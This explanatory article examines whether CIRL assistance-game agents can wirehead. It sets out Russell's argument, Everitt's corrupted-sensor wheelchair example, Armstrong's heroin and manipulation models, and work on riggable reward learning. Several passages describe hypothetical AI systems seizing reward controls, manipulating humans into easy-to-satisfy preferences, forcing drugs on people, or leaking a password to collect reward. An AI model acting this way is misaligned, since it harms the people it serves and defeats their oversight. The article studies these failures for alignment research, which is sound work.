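# CIRL wireheading: can assistance-game agents gain by manipulating human signals?

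## Why an agent that learns from human behaviour was expected not to wirehead

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of an AI system that works for a person but does not initially know what that person wants. The system has to learn the goal from human signals, which are anything the person does or says that the system treats as evidence about the goal. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published the model in 2016, and it soon came up in discussions of wireheading, in which a machine obtains the signs of success without actually succeeding. A CIRL system cannot gain by faking, forcing or otherwise manipulating the human's signals if its model of how the human behaves is right and the human's goal is fixed. If either condition fails, it might be able to gain.

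### Reinforcement learning and wireheading

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number (the reward signal), and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total. The designers try to choose rewards so that a high total goes with good work. Suppose a household robot serves drinks, and its owner carries a remote control with a button that sends the robot a reward of 1 at each press. Serving a drink takes ten minutes, and the owner then presses the button once, so a robot that keeps serving drinks collects 10 in a hundred minutes. A robot that takes the remote control and presses the button once a minute collects 100 in the same time and serves no drinks. The learning algorithm is working correctly if it settles on taking the remote control, because that policy earns more reward, and reward is the only standard the designers gave it.

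The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which a rat could press a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave imaginary agents a "delusion box", a device that alters what the agent observes, and showed that reinforcement learners choose to use it to raise their observed reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that this thought experiment closely matches the rat's situation.

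Existing systems may avoid wireheading only because their world is so small. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's model of the world contains only a board and stones, so no move it can consider would affect the code that computes its reward. Russell argues that a much more capable version would work out that it runs on a computer, find a way to communicate with the people outside, and persuade them to reprogram the reward signal. Where humans supply the signal themselves, he expects a capable reinforcement learner to end up controlling them.

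Russell uses "wireheading" to mean taking over the mechanism that produces the reward signal. A broader sense includes any case where an agent enters or stays in a situation where the evidence of reward is high but the true reward is not, whether or not the agent tampered with anything.

### The CIRL game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a group that included Russell, define a CIRL game as a game for two players, a human and a robot, who receive identical payoffs. It has these parts:

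- a set of world states;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters, written θ (theta), one of which is the true one and fixes what the human wants;
- a reward function R(s, h, r; θ), which turns a state s, a human action h, a robot action r and a value of θ into a number;
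- a prior, that is, a starting probability for each combination of first state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

The game starts with an initial state and a θ drawn from the prior, and θ stays fixed throughout. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward, R(s, h, r; θ). The transition rule then produces the next state.

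Since the human's reward is also the robot's, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though the game specifies neither aim. Russell works through a small example about office supplies, using prices. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. Alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With the robot watching, she makes one of each, worth $1.00, because the robot will then make 50 of each, worth $50.00. If she made two staples, it would make 90 staples, worth $49.50. She therefore gives up ten cents on her own items to gain fifty cents on the robot's. The robot can learn from her choice because it depends on θ, which represents her preferences. If she valued paperclips at 30 cents, she would make two staples.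 The robot would learn nothing about her from two staples it had put on her desk itself.

Every CIRL game has an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible θ. In most games with private information, players must remember much more of the history, because each has to reason about what the other has seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the result by turning the two-player game into a problem for one imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees whatever both players see and, before each move, gives each of them a rule for acting. The human's rule has the form "if θ is this, do that". Both players see every state and action, so θ is the only thing hidden from the coordinator. When the human acts, the coordinator checks which values of θ would have led to that action under the rule and updates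 the probabilities. Only the current state and these probabilities affect what happens next, so the coordinator can ignore the rest of the history.

This result matters for wireheading because it means an optimal CIRL robot needs no tally of past approvals, whereas a reinforcement learner's total reward grows with each press of the button. An approval affects what the CIRL robot does next only by changing its belief about θ, and that change is useful only if it leads to better choices for the human.

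### Signals as evidence

Russell was making this argument against wireheading by January 2017. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides for a talk, Russell (2017) called the mathematical framework of reinforcement learning wrong because it treats reward signals as actual rewards. He argued that a reward signal is a human action that provides information about the true reward, and that "hijacking the mechanism loses information".

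*Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Russell, gives the fullest version of the argument. Russell notes that the standard theory assumes reward reaches the agent from outside its environment, whereas a real robot shares an environment with the human who rewards it and can act on that human. He proposes treating what the environment supplies as information about reward, rather than as reward itself. When a person gives the robot a score of 7, their choice of that number is evidence, possibly noisy, of what they prefer. Russell concludes that a robot can only be worse off if it tampers with the source in a way that masks the underlying signal. He also concludes that if the robot's task is to maximise the human's original reward function, it gains nothing by changing the human into someone easier to please.

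*Human Compatible* illustrates the same idea with true rewards that accumulate as "brownie points in heaven" and a reward signal that is at best a running report of the score. Forging the report doesn't raise the score, and it leaves the learner unable to find out what the score is. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx extends the idea to minds in general, arguing that a manufactured reward signal is misleading evidence about value, much as an optical illusion is misleading evidence about distance.

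A small calculation shows what forgery costs. Let the robot with the remote control now be a CIRL robot. Its owner wants either tea or coffee, and the robot gives each a probability of 1/2. The right drink is worth 1 to the owner, and so to the robot, and the wrong one is worth 0. The robot can ask "Coffee?" and wait for the owner to press "yes" or "no", or it can press "yes" itself. Bayes' rule gives its belief after a "yes":

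P(coffee | yes) = P(yes | coffee) × 1/2 ÷ [P(yes | coffee) × 1/2 + P(yes | tea) × 1/2]

An honest owner presses "yes" if she wants coffee and "no" if she wants tea, so P(yes | coffee) is 1 and P(yes | tea) is 0. The robot's belief that she wants coffee rises to 1 after a "yes" and falls to 0 after a "no". Either way the robot serves the right drink, and its expected reward is 1. If the robot presses "yes" itself, it does so whichever drink she wants, so both probabilities are 1 and its belief stays at 1/2. It then serves the right drink half the time, and its expected reward is 1/2.

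Forging the answer therefore leaves the robot half a drink worse off. An ordinary reinforcement learner that received a reward of 1 for every "yes" would have the opposite incentive, because it would average 1/2 by asking honestly and get 1 every time by forging.

The result does not depend on a perfectly reliable owner. If she presses the wrong button one time in five, her real answer still lets the robot choose correctly four times in five. Forging gains nothing when asking annoys her, either. If the question annoys her by more than half a drink's worth, the robot does best to skip it and guess, which does exactly as well as forging and doesn't require reaching for the remote control. A robot that is already certain about θ, or whose owner presses at random, neither gains nor loses by spoiling the signal, so Russell's "worse off" should strictly read "no better off".

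Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the CIRL paper, applies the same reasoning to human oversight. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI X-risk Research Podcast, he described the off-switch game, in which a robot can take a planned action, turn itself off, or let a person decide between the two. The robot has an incentive to let the person decide when it is uncertain how good the action is and knows that the person's behaviour carries information about that. A person who presses the switch is probably stopping something bad, so a robot that blocks the switch loses that information.

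The reasoning above concerns an agent whose only objective is the human's reward. Separating a signal from the agent's payoff gives less protection if the agent has other goals that the signal could serve. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) studies language models that grade their own work and sets out conditions under which controlling the grade beats doing the task. Keeping the grade out of the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate it, but Africa and Ting caution that a model that understands its own situation might still inflate its grades for another purpose, such as influencing whether its developers deploy it. A CIRL robot has no such purpose by definition, though a trained system may not match that definition.

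### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on θ being fixed. It is fixed in a standard CIRL game, and Russell's essay ensures this by naming the human's *original* reward function as the target. In his book, he instead says that machines should serve people's current preferences and respond as those change. This is more attractive ethically, but it weakens the protection, because a robot that serves whatever preferences people come to have may do better by giving them ones that are easy to satisfy. Russell warns that a machine might deliberately modify human preferences for this reason, and he believes that the algorithms that select social media content already do something similar when they make users more predictable. He considers a flat ban on changing preferences impossible, since any useful robot will affect the people who live with it, and suggests that machines might learn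 which processes of preference change people find acceptable. Stuart Armstrong's objection to learning agents concerns this general kind of influence, over what the human does or comes to want.

The human must also know θ. Russell means only that people act as if they had a reward function, much as they can tell "cat" from "cut" without being able to write down the acoustic rule. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the assumption is "wrong but perhaps useful", and that how wrong it is depends on what θ stands for. If θ is something like a person's deepest considered welfare, it may well be constant, but it is doubtful that the person can identify it, and its connection with behaviour may be very complicated. If θ is closer to how someone feels from day to day, people act on it more or less directly, but it plainly changes. It is hard to find a reading of θ that makes it plausibly both constant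 and known to the human.

The robot also needs a human model, an assumption about how behaviour depends on θ. In the drinks example, this model consisted of two probabilities, and the whole calculation depended on them. If the robot had attributed its own press to the owner, it would have become sure of coffee and been wrong half the time. Real behaviour is much harder to model because people's actions don't always achieve what they want. As Russell remarks, one player usually loses a game of chess, but not on purpose. Errors in the model matter even more when people and robots rely on a code. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that strategies in which the human's actions serve only as messages can achieve optimal learning, but can perform arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes them by a different scheme from the one the human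 used.

A robot can also go wrong if the truth is not among the possibilities it considers. In an example of Russell's, a robot is certain that a woman values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when she actually values it at 12. More evidence only makes the robot surer that the figure is 25. Once it is sure, it expects to learn nothing more from her signals and loses its reason to protect them. Hadfield-Menell described to Filan a simulated game in which a person repeatedly told a robot which of ten actions to take. When the robot's model lacked enough of the features that determined what the person wanted, the robot could disobey in the first round, and it never really recovered. Irrelevant features did little harm, because the robot eventually ruled them out.

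The last two assumptions concern what the players can see. First, the robot in a CIRL game observes every human action correctly. Tom Everitt drops this assumption at the start of his argument that CIRL agents can wirehead. Second, both players see the entire state of the world, so only θ is hidden. Later work on assistance games, the broader family to which CIRL belongs, studies what an assistant does when each side sees only part of the state. Hadfield-Menell calls CIRL the simplest base case of that family. He told Filan that the game people will actually play with advanced AI involves many people, rewards that change over time and a great deal of partial information.

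## Tom Everitt's argument: the agent misreads the human's actions

In 2017 Tom Everitt, then at the Australian National University and later at DeepMind, asked what happens if a CIRL agent can misread the human's actions. A real robot learns what people do through sensors and software, which can fail. Everitt concluded that a CIRL agent can end up wireheading even though it has no incentive to seek false evidence. Recent work on assistance games, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), still assumes that the assistant correctly observes the human's action before acting.

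Everitt made the argument in a short post, "CIRL Wireheading", using an example developed with Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalized the argument in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017).

The post defines wireheading as being in a state where the reward the agent observes through its sensors differs from the reward a human supervisor would assign. An agent that hijacks its reward channel reaches such a state, with high observed reward and low true reward. So does a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. Everitt calls these states corrupt, and argues that anyone who accepts that reinforcement learners can reach them should accept that CIRL agents can reach states where they misread the human.

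According to Everitt and colleagues, some researchers at the time held that CIRL agents were safe because they use their observations only as evidence. Others replied that a CIRL agent never observes the reward itself, only the actions it leads the human to take, and so is just as vulnerable as a reinforcement learner.

### Two worlds that look the same

The example has two states, s1 and s2. They could be two rooms between which a motorised wheelchair carries its owner. The robot that drives the chair has three actions. Action a1 takes the chair to room 1 and a2 takes it to room 2, both without fail. Action w lets the owner decide, by pushing a lever towards one room or the other. In room 1 the lever does nothing and the chair stays where it is. In room 2 it works, but unreliably:

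- a push towards room 1 moves the chair there with probability 1 − p, and otherwise the chair stays in room 2;
- a push towards room 2 keeps the chair there with probability 0.5 + p, and otherwise the chair moves to room 1.

The robot knows neither p nor which room the owner prefers. It reads the lever through a sensor, which works in room 1 but might not work in room 2. Whenever it chooses w in room 2, it reads a push towards room 2. Everitt and colleagues give it two hypotheses that would explain this:

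| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Room the owner prefers | Room 1 | Room 2 |
| Value of p | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sensor in room 2 | Misreads the lever | Works |
| Owner's actual push in room 2 | Towards room 1 | Towards room 2 |
| Push the robot reads | Towards room 2 | Towards room 2 |
| Chance that the chair moves to room 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

Under both hypotheses the robot reads the same push every time and sees the chair leave room 2 half the time. Everything it observes therefore has the same probability, L, under H1 as under H2. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that a working sensor is more likely than a faulty one, and gives H2 a probability of 0.9. Bayes' rule then gives

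P(H2 | observations) = 0.9 × L ÷ (0.9 × L + 0.1 × L) = 0.9

however long it watches. If the preferred room is worth 1 per step and the other room 0, the robot expects 0.9 per step from staying in room 2 and 0.1 from staying in room 1. It chooses a2 from then on. If H1 is true, it earns nothing for as long as it runs, while its owner keeps wanting to leave.

The robot has made no reasoning error. If sensors work in nine out of ten such cases, staying in room 2 is its best available policy, but it has no way to tell when the sensors have failed.

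### When the chair's movements give the error away

Everitt's post contains a slightly different version, in which the agent knows the transition probabilities. This makes a large difference, though the post's swapping of the labels for the two human actions does not. Suppose the robot knows that the chair moves to room 1 after 80% of pushes towards room 1 and only 20% of pushes towards room 2. The owner pushes towards room 1, but the faulty sensor reports a push towards room 2. The robot then sees the chair move to room 1 more often than the reported push would predict. Each time the chair leaves room 2, the odds that the sensor is faulty rise by a factor of four, and each time it stays they fall by the same factor. If the odds start at 9 to 1 that the sensor works, ten rounds with eight departures and two stays bring them to about 455 to 1 that it is faulty.

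The agent in the post assumes that states are not corrupt "unless there is evidence to the contrary", and these movements would be such evidence. The example therefore fails when the probabilities are known and the owner's choice affects where the chair goes. If her choice has no effect, she has no reason to prefer one push to the other, so the robot can learn nothing from it.

Leaving p unknown, as the paper does, barely repairs the example. Since p must lie between 0 and 0.5, an owner who prefers room 1 leaves room 2 between 50% and 100% of the time, and one who prefers room 2 leaves it between 0% and 50%. The ranges overlap only at 50%, the case that Everitt and colleagues chose. If the sensor misreads the lever and p is 0.3, the chair leaves 70% of the time, which no value of p would produce if the sensor worked. A robot that considered every value of p would eventually detect the fault.

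A CIRL agent is easiest to mislead where it understands the effects of human actions least. If the robot has no idea how the effects of the two pushes are related, a departure rate of 70% could mean that the owner wants to leave, or that she wants to stay and the lever is bad. The robot never reads a push towards room 1, so it has no record of what that push does. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a wireheading state requires a much more elaborate construction for a CIRL agent than for a reinforcement learner, and that CIRL agents may therefore be less vulnerable.

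### Treating reward as evidence is not enough

The two-room example belongs to a more general theory. The usual model in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition rule and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward the agent observes. This function returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward in uncorrupted states. They measure an agent's failure by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

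If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can do well in every world. For every world there is a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function differs so that the agent observes the same thing in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

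They then make the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states to q, removing traps, letting the agent stay in any state and making high rewards common. In this setting they compare an ordinary reinforcement learner, which maximises observed reward, with what they call a CR agent, which maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. They describe CIRL as one approach to building CR agents. They prove in Theorem 16 that both agents can still have almost the greatest possible regret.

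The proof works by swapping the true rewards of two states. Suppose there are ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the CR agent settles on the one it thinks best, say the state where it observes 1. But the same observations could come from a world with just two corrupt states, where the state with observed reward 1 has a true reward of 0.1 and the state with observed reward 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so in the second it stays in the wrong state and loses 0.9 per step. With n states that might be corrupt, the loss is 1 − 1/n. The proof requires only that the agent's prior lead it to favour a single state eventually, and almost every prior does.

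Everitt and colleagues conclude that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet". This follows from their theorem, but the theorem concerns the worst world in a set, and an agent with a well-chosen prior might rarely encounter that world. The theorem also concerns agents that observe a reward for each state, whereas a CIRL agent observes human actions, from which it can learn about more than its current state.

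### Cross-checking from other states

This difference matters because a reinforcement learner learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state. If the shower inflates the reward signal, nothing the robot observes elsewhere will contradict it. An agent that could learn about the shower from the kitchen, for instance by asking someone there, could compare what it learned with the signal it gets in the shower.

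Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 19 covers the case where at most q states distort what the agent observes from them. The agent can then learn every state's true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. One safe state is enough because the agent can trust what it observes there. With more than 2q states, at most q of the observations can be wrong, so the majority must be right. If q is 2, at least three of five observations are true. Under the same conditions, a CR agent's average regret falls to zero over time.

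Reinforcement learning meets these conditions only if there is no corruption. Two other methods can meet them under fairly realistic assumptions. An agent that learns values from stories can get information about any state from almost anywhere, and one that learns from careful human evaluations can receive them in a laboratory where its designers have checked the sensors. Everitt and colleagues call inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour, "a borderline case". A person's choice in one state is evidence about the states it could lead to, but usually only those a few steps away, so too few other states may provide evidence about each state for a majority vote.

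In the wheelchair example, the robot can compare the two rooms only by watching the owner in room 2, where the sensor may be faulty. If the lever could also take her from room 1 to room 2, her choice in room 1 would reliably show which room she prefers, because the sensor works there. Everitt's post considers a rule under which an agent trusts an estimate of a state's reward only once several sources support it. This might help somewhat, but a cluster of corrupt states with matching reward estimates could play the same role as s2. In the theorem, a larger cluster means a larger q, so the agent needs more reports to outweigh it.

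Where cross-checking is impossible, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent pick at random among the states that look good instead of taking the best-looking one. They tested this with reinforcement learners on a small grid, where one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and a few good tiles gave a reward of 0.9. A standard learner spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, averaging 0.924 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward. The randomising agents had about the same observed reward, but their true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, with large differences between runs. The experiment did not include a CIRL agent.

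The majority vote works for faulty sensors because the fault depends on where the agent is. It protects less against a human who makes the same mistake everywhere, and Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational behaviour probably needs different assumptions.

### Objections to the example

One commenter on the post noticed that the agent can move from s1 to s2 but the supervisor cannot, and asked what would happen if both had the same actions. Everitt answered that the agent doesn't need to be able to move there, since the transition could happen at random. His argument requires that the agent can force a stay in s2 and that the human's actions in s1 reveal nothing about s2.

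The forced stay is essential. Suppose H1 is true, chance has brought the chair to room 2, and the robot can only push the lever, with the same effects as its owner. The robot favours H2 at odds of 9 to 1, so it pushes towards room 2. Under H2 the chair would still leave half the time, but under H1 it never leaves. Four stays in a row have a probability of 1/16 under H2 and 1 under H1, which shifts the odds to 16 to 9 for H1. The robot would then start pushing towards room 1. In the original example, a2 keeps the chair in room 2 without testing the lever, so the robot never learns that H1 is true.

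Everitt's other condition depends on how the owner behaves. In room 1 both pushes have the same effect, so she could safely push the lever towards the room she prefers as a signal to the robot. Like the human in Russell's paperclip example, she has a reason to teach. If the robot expected the signal, a single push would show it which room she prefers. The example therefore describes a human who steers the robot but does not teach it, and it leaves open whether a pair playing the best joint strategy would have the same problem.

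Another commenter disliked the reliance on a sensory error and thought it would be more natural to replace the human in s2 with a simple automated system that the agent mistakes for a person, or to drop the assumption that people act perfectly according to their preferences. Everitt defended the misreading by citing adversarial examples, inputs that cause neural networks to make mistakes, and agreed that a person who acts irrationally in some state, for instance because of drugs or propaganda, could fit much the same model. Everitt had preferred the sensory error because it doesn't require an irrational human, and because the post was about the agent "wireheading itself (in some sense)", not about wireheading the human.

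The qualification "in some sense" is important. A year earlier, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Everitt and Hutter, used the word for problems that arise when agents subvert evidence or reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* defines it as manipulating the measurement process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Everitt and co-authors, applies it to an agent that tampers with the program that computes its reward, and treats influence on the feedback that trains this program as a separate problem. The wheelchair robot does none of these things. The sensor was faulty before the robot arrived, and the robot stays because it thinks its owner likes the room.

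The agent would also give up as much as 0.1 reward per step for a reliable reading of the lever, because it could then expect 1 per step instead of 0.9. A reinforcement learner whose reward came from the faulty sensor would give up nothing for that reading. Everitt's example is consistent with Russell's claim that an assistance-game agent gains nothing by corrupting its evidence, but it refutes the stronger claim that having nothing to gain is enough to keep the agent out of corrupt states.

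Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, answered a related objection, and his answer applies here too. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that a robot uncertain about its goal will eventually learn all it can and then have no reason to let people correct it. Shah replied that this is a problem only if the robot's belief about the reward is wrong, because a robot with a correct belief will already know what people want by the time it has nothing left to learn. He added that a wrong model of how observations arise could also cause trouble.

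A commenter answered that an AI might describe the world in terms unlike ours, predict events at least as well as we do, and still attribute the wrong values to the human. Shah was willing to count this as a wrong belief about the reward. The commenter was wary of calling a belief wrong when it makes the same predictions as the right one, because people might then expect more data to correct it. H1 and H2 are a small example, since no amount of watching from room 2 will distinguish them. Russell's advice that a machine should never assign zero probability to any possibility doesn't help either, because the robot assigns the truth a probability of 0.1 throughout.

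## Stuart Armstrong's argument: the agent influences what the human does

In Everitt's example, the robot misreads a push that it did nothing to cause. A year earlier, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had raised a different worry, that an agent might read every human action correctly and still go wrong because it had caused the action. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), he argued that an agent whose goal depends on what it learns has an incentive to learn something convenient, and that CIRL does not remove this incentive.

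If the agent models people as perfectly rational and can predict and manipulate what they do, it could make the human confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. Armstrong thought that a model that allowed for human error would not help, since the agent could also manipulate the evidence about which actions count as errors. In the comments he gave the example of a robot that must deliver something to either a home or an office, and whose rule is to deliver to the home if the human says "home" when asked. The office trip uses more energy, so the robot will make the human say "home" if it can.

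### Why fixed values leave nothing to push

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the pressure disappears if the human's values are fixed before the agent's first action. Evidence may raise or lower a Bayesian agent's belief, but whatever the agent does, the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, equals its present belief. This is why forging a "yes" in the drinks example left the robot's belief at 1/2.

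Christiano argued that even a badly wrong model would not produce the behaviour Armstrong feared. An agent might assume that people are perfectly reliable, so that anyone who says they like death really does, and it might easily be able to get someone to say so. If the agent believes the statement, it must not realise that its own action caused the person to make it. In that case, it did not expect the action to have that effect and had no reason to take it. Christiano allowed two exceptions. Designers might give the agent a fixed rule for turning observations into values, as with the delivery robot, or they might use a model in which the agent's actions determine what the human values. He did not expect them to do either.

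Jessica Taylor made the same point with numbers. An agent gives a probability of 0.4 to the human liking heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to a human who likes it and −5 to one who doesn't, and going without is worth 0. Whether or not the agent administers heroin, the human then says whether they like it, and is right 80% of the time. The expected value of administering it is

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1

The agent leaves the human alone because it would learn just as much that way. Because it fails to foresee that heroin would change the human's answer, it doesn't plan to exploit the change.

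Taylor then tried to reconstruct an agent that would behave as Armstrong described. This agent infers values with the 80% model but predicts behaviour with a second, more accurate one, in which a human who has taken heroin always says "I like it". Before acting, it works out what it will believe after hearing those words:

P(likes heroin | "I like it") = 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73

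Given that belief, heroin has an expected value of 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3, so the agent administers it. An agent that used the accurate model for both purposes would not treat the words as evidence, so its belief would stay at 0.4 and the expected value at −1. Taylor objected that the two-model design is inconsistent with the CIRL literature and that, as far as she knew, nobody had recommended it.

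### A preference that depends on being forced

Armstrong answered, "No, that's not it!" His agent has a single set of beliefs, which it updates by Bayes' rule. In a follow-up post, *Heroin model*, he described an agent that can either force heroin on a human or leave them alone. The human then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. In fact, people desperately seek heroin if the agent forces it on them and mildly avoid it otherwise.

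The agent assumes that people are rational and that their preferences never change. It does, however, allow for conditional preferences, such as liking heroin a lot if the agent forces it on you and mildly disliking it if not. With five possible attitudes in each of the two situations, there are 25 possible preferences. The agent starts out thinking that heroin is probably bad:

| Preference | Starting probability | Value of forcing heroin | Value of leaving the human alone |
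|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike | 0.45 | −2 | 2 |
| Mild dislike | 0.45 | −1 | 1 |
| All others together | 0.1 | At most 2 | At least −2 |

Forcing heroin on the human is therefore worth at most −1.15 and leaving them alone is worth at least 1.15, so the agent leaves them alone. If the agent instead learns how people respond in both situations before it acts, only one of the 25 preferences makes both responses rational: liking heroin a lot if forced to take it and mildly disliking it otherwise. Under that preference, forcing heroin is worth 2 and leaving the human alone is worth 1, so the agent forces it.

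Christiano's argument doesn't rule out this agent. The agent knows that its action will cause the craving, but still treats the craving as half of a conditional preference the human had all along. The error is in its model of the human. Heroin overrides what people wanted before, so a craving that follows it is not evidence of their earlier wishes. If the model reflected this, only the mild avoidance would count as evidence. Even if the agent had put all of the remaining 0.1 probability on the harmful conditional preference, it would then value forcing heroin at about −0.45 and leave the human alone. Better predictions make the uncorrected agent behave worse, and Armstrong stresses that it cannot find its error by watching people, because some conditional preference will fit whatever they do.

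A commenter on *Heroin model* pointed out that the human never decides whether the agent forces heroin on them, so their behaviour cannot show whether being forced is better or worse than not being forced. Subtracting 1,000 from the value of everything that happens after forcing leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged but makes forcing a terrible choice. Armstrong replied that he had taken the strength of the craving as a sign of high reward. The commenter asked why it wasn't a sign of misery without heroin instead, and Armstrong conceded the point. This weakens his original claim. An agent with a wrong human model may knowingly do something terrible to a person, but whether it prefers to create easily satisfied desires depends on its prior.

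Banning conditional preferences would not solve the problem, because many are harmless, such as Armstrong's example of a person who is given one sock and goes looking for another. More generally, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), showed that behaviour alone does not separate what people value from how irrational they are. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) accepts this result and tests what a learner can do with extra data or assumptions, such as first watching people do tasks whose rewards it knows, or assuming that people are good at what they do.

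Two comments on the 2016 post give second-hand accounts of what CIRL's designers thought. The commenter orthonormal, who had talked with Hadfield-Menell, reported that the CIRL researchers knew about the difficulties and that Hadfield-Menell was planning work on irrational humans. One idea was for the agent to weigh hypotheses about the reward and the human's psychology together. Christiano had discussed a related worry with Russell, about how an agent could settle hard moral questions. His impression was that Russell wanted agents to learn how people would like to deliberate and then carry out that deliberation, but he said he might have misunderstood.

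### A manipulative action inside the CIRL game

Armstrong also formulated the problem as a CIRL game. The game starts in a state that yields no reward, and nothing either player does there affects the next state. One of the robot's possible first actions, a′, manipulates the human, perhaps with drugs, propaganda or brain surgery. After a′, the human behaves like someone whose reward parameter is θ′; otherwise, the human follows the true parameter, θ. The robot knows neither parameter, but it can predict that a′ will change which one the human follows.

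The robot might conclude that θ is the true parameter and that a′ stops the human from acting on it. This conclusion is correct, but nothing in the human's behaviour favours it over other explanations. The robot would already have to know that a′ is manipulative, and a robot that could recognise all its manipulative actions would not have this problem.

The robot might instead conclude that the human is rational and has a compound parameter, θ″, which rewards what θ′ rewards if the robot took a′ and what θ rewards if it didn't. A standard CIRL game excludes θ″ because rewards in the game depend only on the current state and actions. A designer could make θ″ possible again by recording the robot's first move in the state. Formally, a robot that believes in θ″ is only learning about a fixed parameter. In practice, it chooses between θ and θ′ by choosing its first action, and it will pick a′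 if it expects θ′ to yield more reward. Rescaling the rewards after a′ doesn't change the human's behaviour but can reverse the robot's choice, so the result depends on the prior, as in the heroin example.

A human who foresaw the manipulation might prevent it by using their first action to tell the robot to stick with θ, if they had a clear enough way to say so. The proof that CIRL games have simple optimal strategies does not rule out this manipulation, because a human who abandons θ after a′ is not playing the best strategy for θ.

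### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent can influence what it learns. They define a learning process broadly, as any rule that takes everything the agent did and observed and returns a probability for each reward function. Under this definition, even an agent that writes down its own reward function has a learning process.

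Their main example is a child choosing between careers in banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, whose answer settles the question. Banking pays 10 under the banker's reward function, while medicine pays only 1 under the doctor's, so the child would do better to end up with the banker's. Whether the child can arrange this depends on what the parents would say:

| What the child knows about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
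|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |

A process is riggable if the reward function the agent can expect to end up with depends on its own policy. In the first row, the child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask. In the second, that choice does not change the odds of any career, but if the parents happen to disagree, the career still depends on whom the child asks. In the third, the answer reveals a fact about the world that the child cannot affect. Such a process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the environment alone fixes the probability of each reward function and the agent only learns which environment it is in.

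Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one may still allow manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it gets a reward if the other side wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

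In *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (2018), Armstrong explains why rigging matters for agents that learn values. In his example, a bot guards the secret part of a forum and is rewarded for admitting users who know the password. If the bot can only send a fixed request for the password, it learns which users know it. But if it can send any message, its best policy is to tell everyone the password and let them in. Armstrong counts this as wireheading because the agent controls what it is supposed to be learning about. Everitt's wheelchair robot does not wirehead by this definition, because it influences nothing.

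### Giving up reward, and a counterfactual remedy

Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose a policy that is worse than an alternative under every reward function it might learn. In the earlier example, the child's mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both the banker's reward function (10 against 9) and the doctor's (1 against 0).

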